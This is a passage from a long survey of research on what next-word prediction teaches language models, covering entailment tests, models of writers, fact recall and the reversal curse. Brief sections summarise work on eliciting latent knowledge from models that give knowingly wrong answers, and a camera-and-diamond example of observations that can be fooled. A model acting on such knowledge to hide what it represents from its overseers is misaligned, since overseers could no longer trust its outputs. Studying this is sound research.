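The proof is an answer to Bender and Koller's claim that text contains only form, since it derives a fact about meaning from the probabilities of strings alone. But that fact is about which sentences entail which others, and the proof requires only that people write what they believe, not that their beliefs are true. An ideal model of such text would reveal that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" entails "Australia has a capital", but might not reveal that the first sentence is false. The proof is also consistent with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary language that has the same statistics as English, because its sentences could entail one another in the same pattern as English sentences and still be about different things.

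The theorem also requires an ideal model. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text it would take to get good enough probabilities by counting sentences. For four-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as much. A language model might need less text because it can generalise to sentences it has never seen. In a toy language with seven expressions and three possible states of the world, simple models that predicted each expression from the previous two separated entailed pairs from others better than chance.

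They doubted that this would work for ordinary language models. The formula depends on p(y y), the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do this, so a model can be badly wrong about this probability with almost no effect on its loss.

### A test that worked backwards

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on twelve real models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They turned the equation into a score:

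score = log p(x y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y y) + log p(y, end)

According to the theory, the score is near zero when x entails y and higher when y adds information. Researchers calculated the score for sentence pairs that people had already labeled, and checked how well it separated entailed pairs from the rest.

The scores separated entailed pairs from non-entailed ones on all four broad collections of sentences, though far from perfectly. But entailed pairs tended to have higher scores, the opposite of what the theory predicted. This means the models gave a sentence a higher probability when it followed logically from what came before. The predicted direction worked better only for some narrow types of sentence, such as those that differ in "and" or "or". The results were similar when contradictions were left out, so contradictions didn't explain the reversal.

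Merrill and colleagues suspected that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. They searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. The share of such sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in news, while speakers who always avoided redundancy should produce no more than a few in 100,000. A restaurant reviewer who had complained about the lemon in a beer added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Other writers ended with a summary or drew a conclusion from what they had just written.

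They first tried to explain the reversal by supposing that writers repeat themselves in case readers miss something, but a version of the test that allowed for this still worked only backwards. They now think it more promising that writers like to state a conclusion after explaining it, because the explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in. That account doesn't yet predict for which types of sentence the test should reverse, and they admit that systematic errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

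The result supports part of the case for prediction. Better predictors generally did better on the broad collections, and the scores of a model called Pythia improved as its training went on, as one would expect if learning to predict text makes a model somewhat sensitive to meaning. But the theorem doesn't explain this, because it predicted the opposite pattern. A less interesting explanation is also possible. Sentences that follow from each other often share words and a topic, so a model might get a fair number of pairs right just by assigning higher probability to related sentences. The comparison with a baseline based on sentence length doesn't rule this out.

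### How much of the world is worth modelling

Much of the argument concerns perfect prediction, which no model achieves. That isn't enough to support Sutskever's claim that each gain in accuracy brings a more detailed picture of the world. The umbrella example shows that accuracy can improve without one, since the table of word pairs contains nothing about rain but still saves 0.32 of the 0.53 bits per report that knowing the weather could save. Researchers have since used board games and simulated orbits to test whether accurate predictors learn the process behind their data.

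The improvement in prediction also shrinks. In the umbrella example, the estimate of rain lowers the loss by 0.32 bits at the second report, 0.09 at the third and 0.06 at the fourth. Identifying the murderer lowers the loss by three bits, but the total loss over a 100,000-word novel is about 300,000 bits if the average word contributes three. A model that learned to follow every plot perfectly but improved at nothing else would barely lower its average loss, while getting slightly better at common phrases would lower the loss on every page.

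Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, accept this and still think that capable models have to predict the world. They expect "diminishing returns on token prediction accuracy with more world simulation", so a model should represent a writer's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events only roughly. They find it implausible that a highly capable model could represent the writer and nothing else, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. For example, a football reporter's next sentence depends on who has just scored.

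Text may depend only on what its writer believes about the world, though. To predict what forum posters who think Sydney is the capital of Australia will write, a model needs to learn what they believe, and knowing about Canberra doesn't help. The same could be true of the umbrella example. If the reporters never looked outside and just repeated the morning's forecast, the best predictor would track the forecast, even on days when it was wrong.

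Yudkowsky's example of the results sections of scientific papers is a good reply to the strongest version of this objection. The scientists copied their numbers from an instrument, and nobody knew them in advance. A predictor that knew only the scientists' earlier beliefs would predict the numbers less accurately than one that also knew some physics. Much other text also reports what its writer had just learned from the world, including weather records, match results and the crash statistics that Gordon and Van Durme used.

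Even so, the model has to predict the written record of the world. Hubinger and colleagues compare writing, collecting and filtering the training text to a camera pointed at the world. A good predictor has to model both the world and the camera, and it has no access to anything that leaves no trace in the pictures. In an example they borrow, a camera guards a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens that shows it still in place, the correct prediction for the next picture is a diamond. Knowing about the thief might help a model predict some later picture, but as long as the screen stays up, training will reward it only for predicting the diamond.

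## The case that prediction teaches a model about writers, and about the world through them

Some researchers think prediction most directly rewards learning about writers. What people write next depends on what they believe, want and know, so it helps a model to estimate who is writing. For example, some forum posters think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model has to learn that they believe this to predict their posts. On this view, the model learns about the world through what writers have learned about it.

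### Consistent authors, inconsistent text

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that any clue about a document's author helps a model predict the document's next word. Critics often object that web text comes from unreliable people with no shared viewpoint, and Andreas agrees that the text is inconsistent as a whole. But a model always predicts the next word of a particular document, and a single document usually comes from someone whose beliefs at the time were roughly consistent.

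Andreas borrows a model of human action from philosophy, in which people form intentions based on their beliefs and desires. Someone who believes a restaurant is bad and wants to warn others forms an intention to say so and writes a review. The training text contains only the review, so the network has to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions behind it. In one of his examples, a writer claims that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the best evidence for it. Facts about root vegetables don't help much in predicting the next few words, but knowing what else a person with this belief is likely to believe would help more.

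Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of what a writer, or a person in the text, believes and wants, and that these representations affect what they write next. He gave GPT-3, a 2020 successor to GPT-2, a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When he described Pat as a physicist, the model continued with Pat predicting that both would fall at the same rate. When he wrote instead that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect because there is no air resistance in a vacuum chamber.

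Pat's story is only an illustration, though. OpenAI had already trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, so we can't attribute the story to prediction alone. The same model also wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother always made it for them as a child. Andreas treats such lapses as failures to model an author with coherent beliefs.

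### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

For a cleaner test, Andreas made up an encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one author, without a label for the author's type.

The author has the same role here as the rain in the umbrella example. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. A model that ignores the author gives a probability of 0.5 to the next statement coming from set A. But if the first statement came from set A, the author is A-type with probability 2/3 and O-type with probability 1/3, so the next statement comes from set A with probability

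2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.83

After five statements from set A, this probability is 0.98.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. A probe could identify the author's type from the activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each token is a statement and the sets don't overlap, that is close to the best possible accuracy, because one in 16 O-type authors will have drawn their first five statements from only one set. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-type articles, it wrote like an A-type author 89% of the time.

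This is good evidence that prediction can teach a network about authors nobody has labeled. It is not evidence that the network learns about anything else, since the results would be the same if the statements were nonsense.

Andreas also cites experiments on real text. In one, researchers could make OpenAI's network for Amazon reviews write positive or negative text by fixing the value of the unit that tracked the reviewer's opinion. In another, researchers edited a model's activations so that they represented a beaker in a laboratory procedure as empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas counts this as evidence that models represent writers' beliefs. But the writer of a laboratory procedure usually knows whether the beaker is empty, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model was tracking the writer's belief or the state of the beaker.

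### The simulator and its speakers

In *Simulators* (2022), an essay published by the AI safety company Conjecture, the pseudonymous researcher janus separates the model from its speakers more sharply. Janus calls the network a simulator, and the speakers and characters in its output simulacra. The same network can write both sides of an argument, so the opinions belong to the speakers.

The essay compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade reflects on the student rather than the laws, and another student may pass under the same laws. Similarly, a model's wrong answer may show only that the prompt led it to write as someone who would get the question wrong. Training rewards that mistake, as it does with the documents that name Sydney. The essay adds that a better model of the world helps predict some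 tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, regardless of what anyone believes or wants.

The comparison with physics is weakest for knowledge, and Conjecture's essay warns against applying it there. A student's knowledge of chemistry is in the student's brain, not in the laws of physics. But the prompt "The capital of Australia is" doesn't contain the answer, so the network's parameters have to supply it. Calling the network a simulator doesn't explain how it stores facts that the speakers it simulates disagree about.

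*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar account of assistants, in which pretraining teaches a model a range of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

### Books that contradict each other

skybrian (2020), in *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, suggests that asking what GPT-3 believes is like asking what a library believes. A library can hold two books that say opposite things, because it only stores them. As with the gazetteers and the travel forum, GPT-3 may seem to change its mind about the shape of the earth depending on whether it is continuing a school science text or a flat-earth rant.

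In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask where the meaning of a model's output comes from. They use a comparison between models and libraries, which they trace to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original did. They argue that even a model's new sentences can inherit meaning this way, as long as the model reliably produces intelligible text and does so because its training text was intelligible.

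Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the comparison. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a name for that person and give facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Terror ended. This fits Robespierre, but presumably no book calls him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from a book. They think the simplest explanation may be that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre, although they accept that this depends on a disputed theory of what intentions are.

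In this example, the model used facts about Robespierre under a name that nobody had given him. What it had learned therefore wasn't tied to the wording of any one book, and the facts it stores can't be entirely separate from one another.

### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is wrong

If models learn about writers in this way, a model may represent a fact internally but still get it wrong when continuing text by a speaker who is mistaken about it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this with two invented speakers. They further trained eight pretrained models on questions that mentioned either Alice, who always answers correctly, or Bob, who makes systematic errors. In one set of questions, Bob thinks cities east of Greenwich are in the northern hemisphere and all others are in the southern, so he is right about Tokyo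 but wrong about Sydney and Chicago. In another, he accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, so he agrees that 23 + 45 = 78.

The researchers trained probes to predict Alice's answers from the network's activations on her texts, then applied the probes to Bob's texts. In the middle layers, the probes mostly predicted the correct answers, even though the network went on to write Bob's wrong ones. A probe that had learned to detect whatever the speaker was about to answer would have predicted Bob's wrong answers too. On a scale where 0% means matching Bob's answers and 100% means predicting the correct answers as well as in Alice's texts, the best method scored 89%, or 75% when the questions were also harder than those used to train the probe. In later layers, the probes sometimes predicted Bob's answers.

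The result supports the prediction, but the conditions were favourable. The models had probably learned many of the facts before they were trained on Bob's answers, whereas in pretraining a network trains on accurate and mistaken writers together. Mallen and colleagues also warn that in their light retraining, Alice's and Bob's answers didn't have to compete for space with much other knowledge. They think it implausible that a network's activations constantly carry what every possible speaker knows.

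### One account of the facts, or many

Bob's texts could contain the correct answer without the network using it to work out his wrong answer. A network might store a separate set of facts for each group of similar speakers, or one shared account and a list of where each group differs from it.

Andreas's encyclopedia shows that a separate account of each type of author can be enough to predict the text. The A-type and B-type authors have different lists, and neither list is a distorted version of the other. Andreas concludes that if a model's training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to believe anything, and that only the speakers it produces have beliefs.

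The main argument for a shared account is that it saves space. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of writer and a million facts, and each kind of writer is wrong about 1% of the facts. Separate accounts need a billion entries. A shared account needs 11 million: a million for the facts, plus 10,000 corrections for each kind of writer. A shared account also provides answers for a new speaker invented in a prompt.

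Learning to tell true statements from false ones can also help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a very small network trained on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false statements with other false ones. The network therefore predicts better if it expects a false statement to be followed by another. To recognise a statement as false, it needs something to compare it with. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its loss further. The researchers built the grouping of true and false statements into the text, but they also report supporting evidence from pretrained models.

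Whether a network needs the right answer to predict a wrong one probably depends on the mistake. A natural way to predict that Bob will accept 78 is to work out that the sum is 68 and then raise the first digit. But his answers about hemispheres depend only on longitude, so a network could predict them without knowing any city's latitude. Similarly, a model can predict someone who assumes that every country's largest city is its capital just by knowing each country's largest city. Real networks may well use both methods.

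Researchers could test whether the network works out Bob's answer from the correct one by changing its representation of the correct answer while it is writing as Bob. For example, they could edit the activations so that 23 + 45 came to 58. Bob should then accept 68 if the network works out his answer from the correct one, but still accept 78 if it models him separately. Mallen and colleagues suggest intervening on Alice's representations in Bob's texts as future work. They tried reversing activations along the directions their probes had found, but this had relatively little effect in the middle layers. They suspect this may be because the network handles unusual activations poorly.

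What models write also provides evidence. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models from OpenAI and Google answer surveys in the role of people who knew little about the subject and, according to the prompt, had never heard of a particular item, such as psyllium husk. When asked directly, the two models that the researchers checked never claimed to know the item. But across all five models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". Household chemicals with a bad record scored 0.57 points lower than their invented counterparts. A general preference for real-sounding names can't easily explain both differences.

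We would expect this if the speakers draw on a shared account, but it isn't conclusive. The invented names may not have matched the real ones perfectly, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare the models with people who really hadn't heard of the items. The models had also gone through post-training, so the assistant's knowledge may have leaked into the role for reasons unrelated to how pretraining stores facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looks inside the network to test whether what a model treats as true changes when it plays a historical character.

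Even an account that writers share may be false. A model saves the most space by storing the version most writers agree on, because that version needs the fewest corrections. If 70% of documents name Sydney as Australia's capital, storing Sydney and listing the correct documents as exceptions takes less space than the reverse. The experiments with Alice and Bob can't show whether a model learns the truth or the most common account, because Alice's answers were correct and probably also the usual ones. A better test would use a fact that most writers get wrong but that follows from other things they write. For example, most documents might name Sydney as the capital but mention that the parliament and the embassies are in Canberra.

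## How prediction training stores facts, and which facts it misses

A network has to learn facts from text before it can keep one account of them or several. The simplest way to check whether it has learned a fact is to give it a sentence with that fact missing and see what it fills in.

### Dante was born in a blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built the first broad test of this kind, LAMA (for "language model analysis"). They started from databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. For most relations, they wrote one template sentence by hand, then filled in the subject and left the object blank. Most of the facts came from the public database Wikidata. Others covered births and deaths, or common sense, such as that birds have feathers. They also turned 305 questions about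 Wikipedia articles into unfinished sentences like "The theory of relativity was developed by".

The test counted a model as having stored a fact if the model gave the right word a higher probability than any other word in a shared vocabulary of about 21,000. All the answers were single tokens, and the models got no extra training for the test.

One baseline gave the most common answers for the relation, whatever the subject. Another was a program that extracts facts from sentences. The researchers gave it the Wikipedia sentences that stated the facts and helped it match names.

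| Facts about | Number | BERT-large | Most common answer | Extraction program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Wikidata relations | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% | 33.8% |
| Common sense | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% | not tested |

On the rewritten questions, BERT-large scored 17.4%, while a question-answering system that could search Wikipedia scored 37.5%.

These were good results for a model that wasn't built to store facts. But a program that uses no information about individual subjects can score 22% on the Wikidata facts, and BERT's lead over it depended heavily on the relation. When each subject has one object and each object has one subject, as with countries and capitals, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the program scored 1.8%. When subjects and objects can each have several matches, as with countries that maintain diplomatic relations, BERT-large scored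 24.3% and the program scored 22.0%.

Some of BERT's answers also look like educated guesses. Asked for the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, a close second, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. A model could produce that list just by recognising an Italian name. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that BERT might have learned which names and places appear together without learning what the sentences connecting them mean. But they also found that rewording a query sometimes produced better answers, so they regard their scores as a lower bound on the facts the models had stored.

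### Birds can fly, and birds cannot fly

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into the LAMA sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". For Wikidata relations in which many subjects share an object, BERT-large's first choice stayed the same after negation 45% of the time. For ELMo, an older kind of language model, it stayed the same up to 89% of the time.

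This comparison is an imperfect test of knowledge because people rarely list things that birds cannot do, and when they write "birds cannot", they may be writing about penguins or broken wings. "Fly" could therefore be the best prediction in both cases, even for a model that has stored the fact that most birds fly. Kassner and Schütze noticed a similar pattern in negated sentences about capitals. BERT's top answers after "The capital of X is not" were "listed", "known" and "mentioned". Kassner and Schütze considered these answers appropriate because people write such sentences more often than they deny that some city is a capital.

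Their experiment with artificial text avoids this problem. They invented 200 subjects and described them with ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad", so that anything that "is good" also "is not bad". For 70% of the subjects, the text contained both the positive and the negative sentences, and for the rest it contained only one kind. A BERT network trained from scratch on this text correctly completed 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of those left out. After further training on sentences labeled true or false, it classified new sentences without error. So the network could handle negation, but masked-word prediction hadn't taught it to.

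Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. The model then completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". A plausible wrong answer in front of the sentence lowered accuracy on those same Wikidata relations from 100% to about 40%, and accuracy was still only 59% when 20 neutral sentences separated the misleading word from the blank. A random word lowered accuracy less. Prediction training again partly explains the error, since a word that has just occurred in a text is quite likely to recur.

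BERT dates from 2018, and current models, which are far larger and go through post-training, may not make the same mistakes. But later models also tend to follow simple cues. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the probabilities that models of up to 12 billion parameters give to words from three cues: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its static embedding is to those of the words before it. Early in training, these cues explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but never below half.

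Any good predictor has to match word frequencies much of the time, because they are real features of text, so this result doesn't mean that at least half of what models do is mere co-occurrence. The test also excluded practically all names, because it used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word, so we can't learn from it how models complete a sentence about Dante.

### How many documents it takes

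In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training text. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough. When they read a sample of such documents for 300 questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

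The relation was still strong. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Harder questions probably don't explain the lower scores on rare facts, because people who could read the relevant text did best on the rarest ones.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably explains a small part of the drop, but the experiment is good evidence that the documents themselves cause the recall.

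Larger models stored more facts. By extending the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. This estimate is not very reliable because it extrapolates so far from 2022 models. A model that can look up a relevant document needs to store much less, and the researchers considered this approach more promising.

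### Reciting a biography without being able to use it

Document counts don't measure how the documents are worded. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, always giving the facts in the same order. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The researchers trained networks like GPT-2 until they could recite the biographies almost perfectly. They then taught the networks to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

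The networks could also recite the biographies of the people in this second half, but they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about them. Neither further training on questions nor larger networks helped. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

Probes showed what had gone wrong when the network trained on only one biography per person. A probe applied just after the person's name could identify the employer about 2% of the time, little better than guessing, but one applied just before the employer's name was nearly always right. The network had apparently learned to predict the employer from the birth date, home town and degree, without connecting the employer to the person. When the network trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

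The loss can explain this. If the sentence about Meta always follows the same four sentences, a network can predict "Meta" from them, and connecting it to Anya's name would hardly reduce the loss. If the order varies, the sentence about her employer sometimes comes first, and then only her name can help predict the employer. The results fit this explanation well. The single biographies always began with the birth date, which was the only fact the networks could often retrieve, for about a third of people. Shuffling the sentences of a single biography five times, without rewording them, raised average accuracy to 70%, while five rewordings in a fixed order raised it only to 41%.

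A network doesn't need varied descriptions of every person. Accuracy also rose for people with a single biography if the training text contained varied biographies of others, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the original training text, the network correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest, even when each person had only one biography. Web text includes both questions and many descriptions of famous people, so it probably teaches models to store facts in a more usable form than the first experiment suggests.

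### The wait before the first fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies to find out when a network learns the facts. They generated a new text each time a person came up, and tested the network on wordings it had never seen for that person, so it couldn't score well by reciting a memorised text.

The networks went through three stages. First, they learned which employers exist. With 100 equally common employers, this would bring the loss on an employer's name down to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Then they made no visible progress for a long time. Finally, they started to learn who works where, and the loss fell towards zero. The length of the second stage was almost proportional to the number of people in the text.

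The 6.6-bit saving is available from the start of training, so the delay must come from how the network learns. To predict Anya's employer, the network must carry information from her name to the position just before the employer. A part of the network called attention does this by determining which earlier positions contribute to the current one. Until attention concentrates on the name, a wrong prediction changes how the network processes many irrelevant words and only slightly changes how it processes the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a new network the attention patterns of a trained one, and the delay disappeared.

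An incentive can therefore exist long before training can make much use of it. Factoring large numbers is an extreme case, because a network may never learn to do it. The networks here did get past the delay, and they did so faster when some people appeared much more often than others. But they were then slower to learn about the rest, because those people came up less often. Starting with a small group of people and adding the others later worked better than an even or uneven mixture throughout.

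When the network first learned real facts, it also began giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training text. A network that has learned to give an employer for a name apparently does the same for names that weren't in the training text.

### Tom Cruise's mother

A model can also recall some facts in only one direction. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities and collected 1,573 pairs of celebrity and parent in which it named the parent correctly. When given the parent's name instead, GPT-4 identified the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even with ten attempts at each.

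There are innocent explanations for this. Post-training may have discouraged GPT-4 from giving out information about obscure people, for example. Versions of Meta's Llama without post-training were also much better at naming the parent, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models had read. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings that kept the same order:

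| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After being trained on the statement that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", the model gave her name no higher probability than a random name when asked who directed it. Using larger models, adding more facts, and including examples of other facts in both orders made no difference. The researchers added these facts to pretrained models, but they report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same problem in models trained from scratch.

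This failure is less surprising given how training works. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a sentence of the form "A is B" directly trains a left-to-right model only to predict B after A, not A after B. An optimal predictor would still do better, because people who write "A is B" often also write "B is A", so finding one in a text makes the other more likely. The training objective therefore rewards learning the general pattern, but the networks fail to learn it.

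Changing how a model is trained can help it answer reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that after training on text that gave a name and then a description, GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, could supply the name from the description about 80% of the time, while Llama never could. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this also helped a lot. They argue that adding more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that even trillions of tokens may contain them in only one order.

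The best reply to the reversal curse is that models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. If we tell GPT-4 who Tom Cruise's mother is and then ask who her son is, it answers correctly. The problem must therefore lie in how the network stores or retrieves the fact, not in its logic. A printed phone book has the same limitation. Anyone looking at an entry can read it in either direction, but the book is no use for looking up a name from a number. The reply matters in practice because a model that can search for documents may find the sentence it needs, but it doesn't show that the network's stored knowledge works in both directions.

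### Rules that bend towards probable sentences

A model can only memorise facts about particular people, but it can apply a rule to new cases. Even so, models apply rules better when the answer is a probable piece of text, as we saw earlier with GPT-4 and ciphers. McCoy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to reverse the order of the words in a list, and it got 97% right when the result was a probable sentence but only 53% when it wasn't. It was also better at common versions of a task than at equally simple rare ones. For example, web text contains far more ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places than by 12, and GPT-4 did much better on the 13-place ciphers.

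We would expect this from a predictor that isn't sure it has applied the rule correctly. If two decoded sentences seem about equally consistent with the cipher, the more natural one is the better guess, and in most real text it will be right.

OpenAI's o1 was an early model trained by trial and error to write out its reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. But it did about equally well on the rare and common versions of tasks, unless the tasks were made harder. For example, it did worse at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order only when all the words began with the same letter. Reasoning models have improved greatly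 since then, so the gaps may well be smaller today.

### Facts or phrasings

Whether a network learns a fact doesn't depend on the fact lowering the average loss by some minimum amount. Suppose a fact saves 6.6 bits each time it comes up. If it comes up once in each of ten documents, in a text of 300 billion tokens, it lowers the average loss by about 0.0000000002 bits. If it comes up once in each of 10,000 documents, it lowers the average loss by about 0.0000002 bits, which is still too little to meet any sensible threshold.

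Training adjusts the network after each small batch of text rather than from that average, and a badly predicted name produces a large error signal even if it is rare. Whether the network learns the name probably depends on how often these adjustments happen and how much training on other text undoes them in between. Zucchet and colleagues found that when they trained a finished network on new people, it quickly lost much of the information it had stored about the old ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly helped. Only common facts get this kind of repetition throughout pretraining.

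Storage capacity seems to be less of a constraint. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that networks can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Networks stored considerably more when each document began with the name of its website, apparently because they learned which sites were rich in facts. So a fact's chances of being stored also depend on where it appears.

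Networks trained on varied biographies could answer questions about people even when their training included no questions about those people. They could also predict facts in sentences they had never read, so they must have stored something that doesn't depend on the exact words. But someone who knows a fact about a person can usually recall the fact from the name or the name from the fact, and these networks often can't do both.

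In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested whether networks whose training had overcome the reversal curse stored each fact once, and found little sign that they did. The networks answered reversed questions only if training had required them to predict the name the question asked for, and their activations suggested that they stored each direction separately. The evidence is indirect, and networks trained on richer text may organise facts differently. If the finding holds more generally, a network has to learn "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" separately, even though both describe the same fact.

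## What a model learns when its training text disagrees or is wrong

Unlike the biographies in those experiments, web documents contradict each other, and what a model learns from them can depend on whether people make the same mistake. Suppose that only 40% of documents name Canberra as Australia's capital. If the other 60% are split evenly among six other cities, each of those cities appears in 10%, and a model that only copies the frequencies still gives Canberra the highest probability. If the other 60% all name Sydney, the same model gives Sydney the highest probability.

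A model can give true answers just because they are common in its training text. To find out whether training does more than reproduce these frequencies, researchers have to check whether the model gives true answers a higher probability than their share of the text.

### The same problem, solved rightly and wrongly

Krestnikov designed an experiment to measure this. It is a single-author preprint on small models, but its controls are unusually careful. A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and gave each problem one correct and one wrong step-by-step solution. For example, 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, each wrong solution contains a random slip, which might lead to 2x + 11. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all follow the same false rule. If the rule is to multiply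 only the first term in a bracket, the answer is always 2x + 5. Krestnikov trained networks similar to GPT-2 from scratch on these texts and calculated a score for each problem:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

The sum covers every wrong solution the program could have written for that problem. For random slips, there are 12 of these on average. Half of the solutions in the text are correct, so a model that copies the frequencies scores exactly 50%, however it divides the other half among the wrong solutions.

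| Parameters | Share of the correct solution, random slips | Pairs in which the correct solution wins, random slips | Share of the correct solution, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Researchers usually compare solutions in pairs, checking how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model gives the correct solution 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over 12 wrong ones, because it hasn't memorised which mistake went with which problem. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one is more probable in every comparison, even though the wrong ones together are just as probable. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise result is 37 points above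 chance, but the correct solution's share of the total probability is only nine points above chance.

The three smaller networks showed no preference for correct solutions. Small networks give some probability to solutions that never occurred in the text, so their scores below 50% don't mean they preferred wrong ones. When Krestnikov trained networks on a related set of problems with no errors, the smallest gave correct solutions a share of only 64%, while the largest gave them 99.7%. In a second collection of texts, where the right and wrong solutions belonged to different problems, the preference for correct solutions already appeared at 12 million parameters, and the score reached 59.4% at 86 million.

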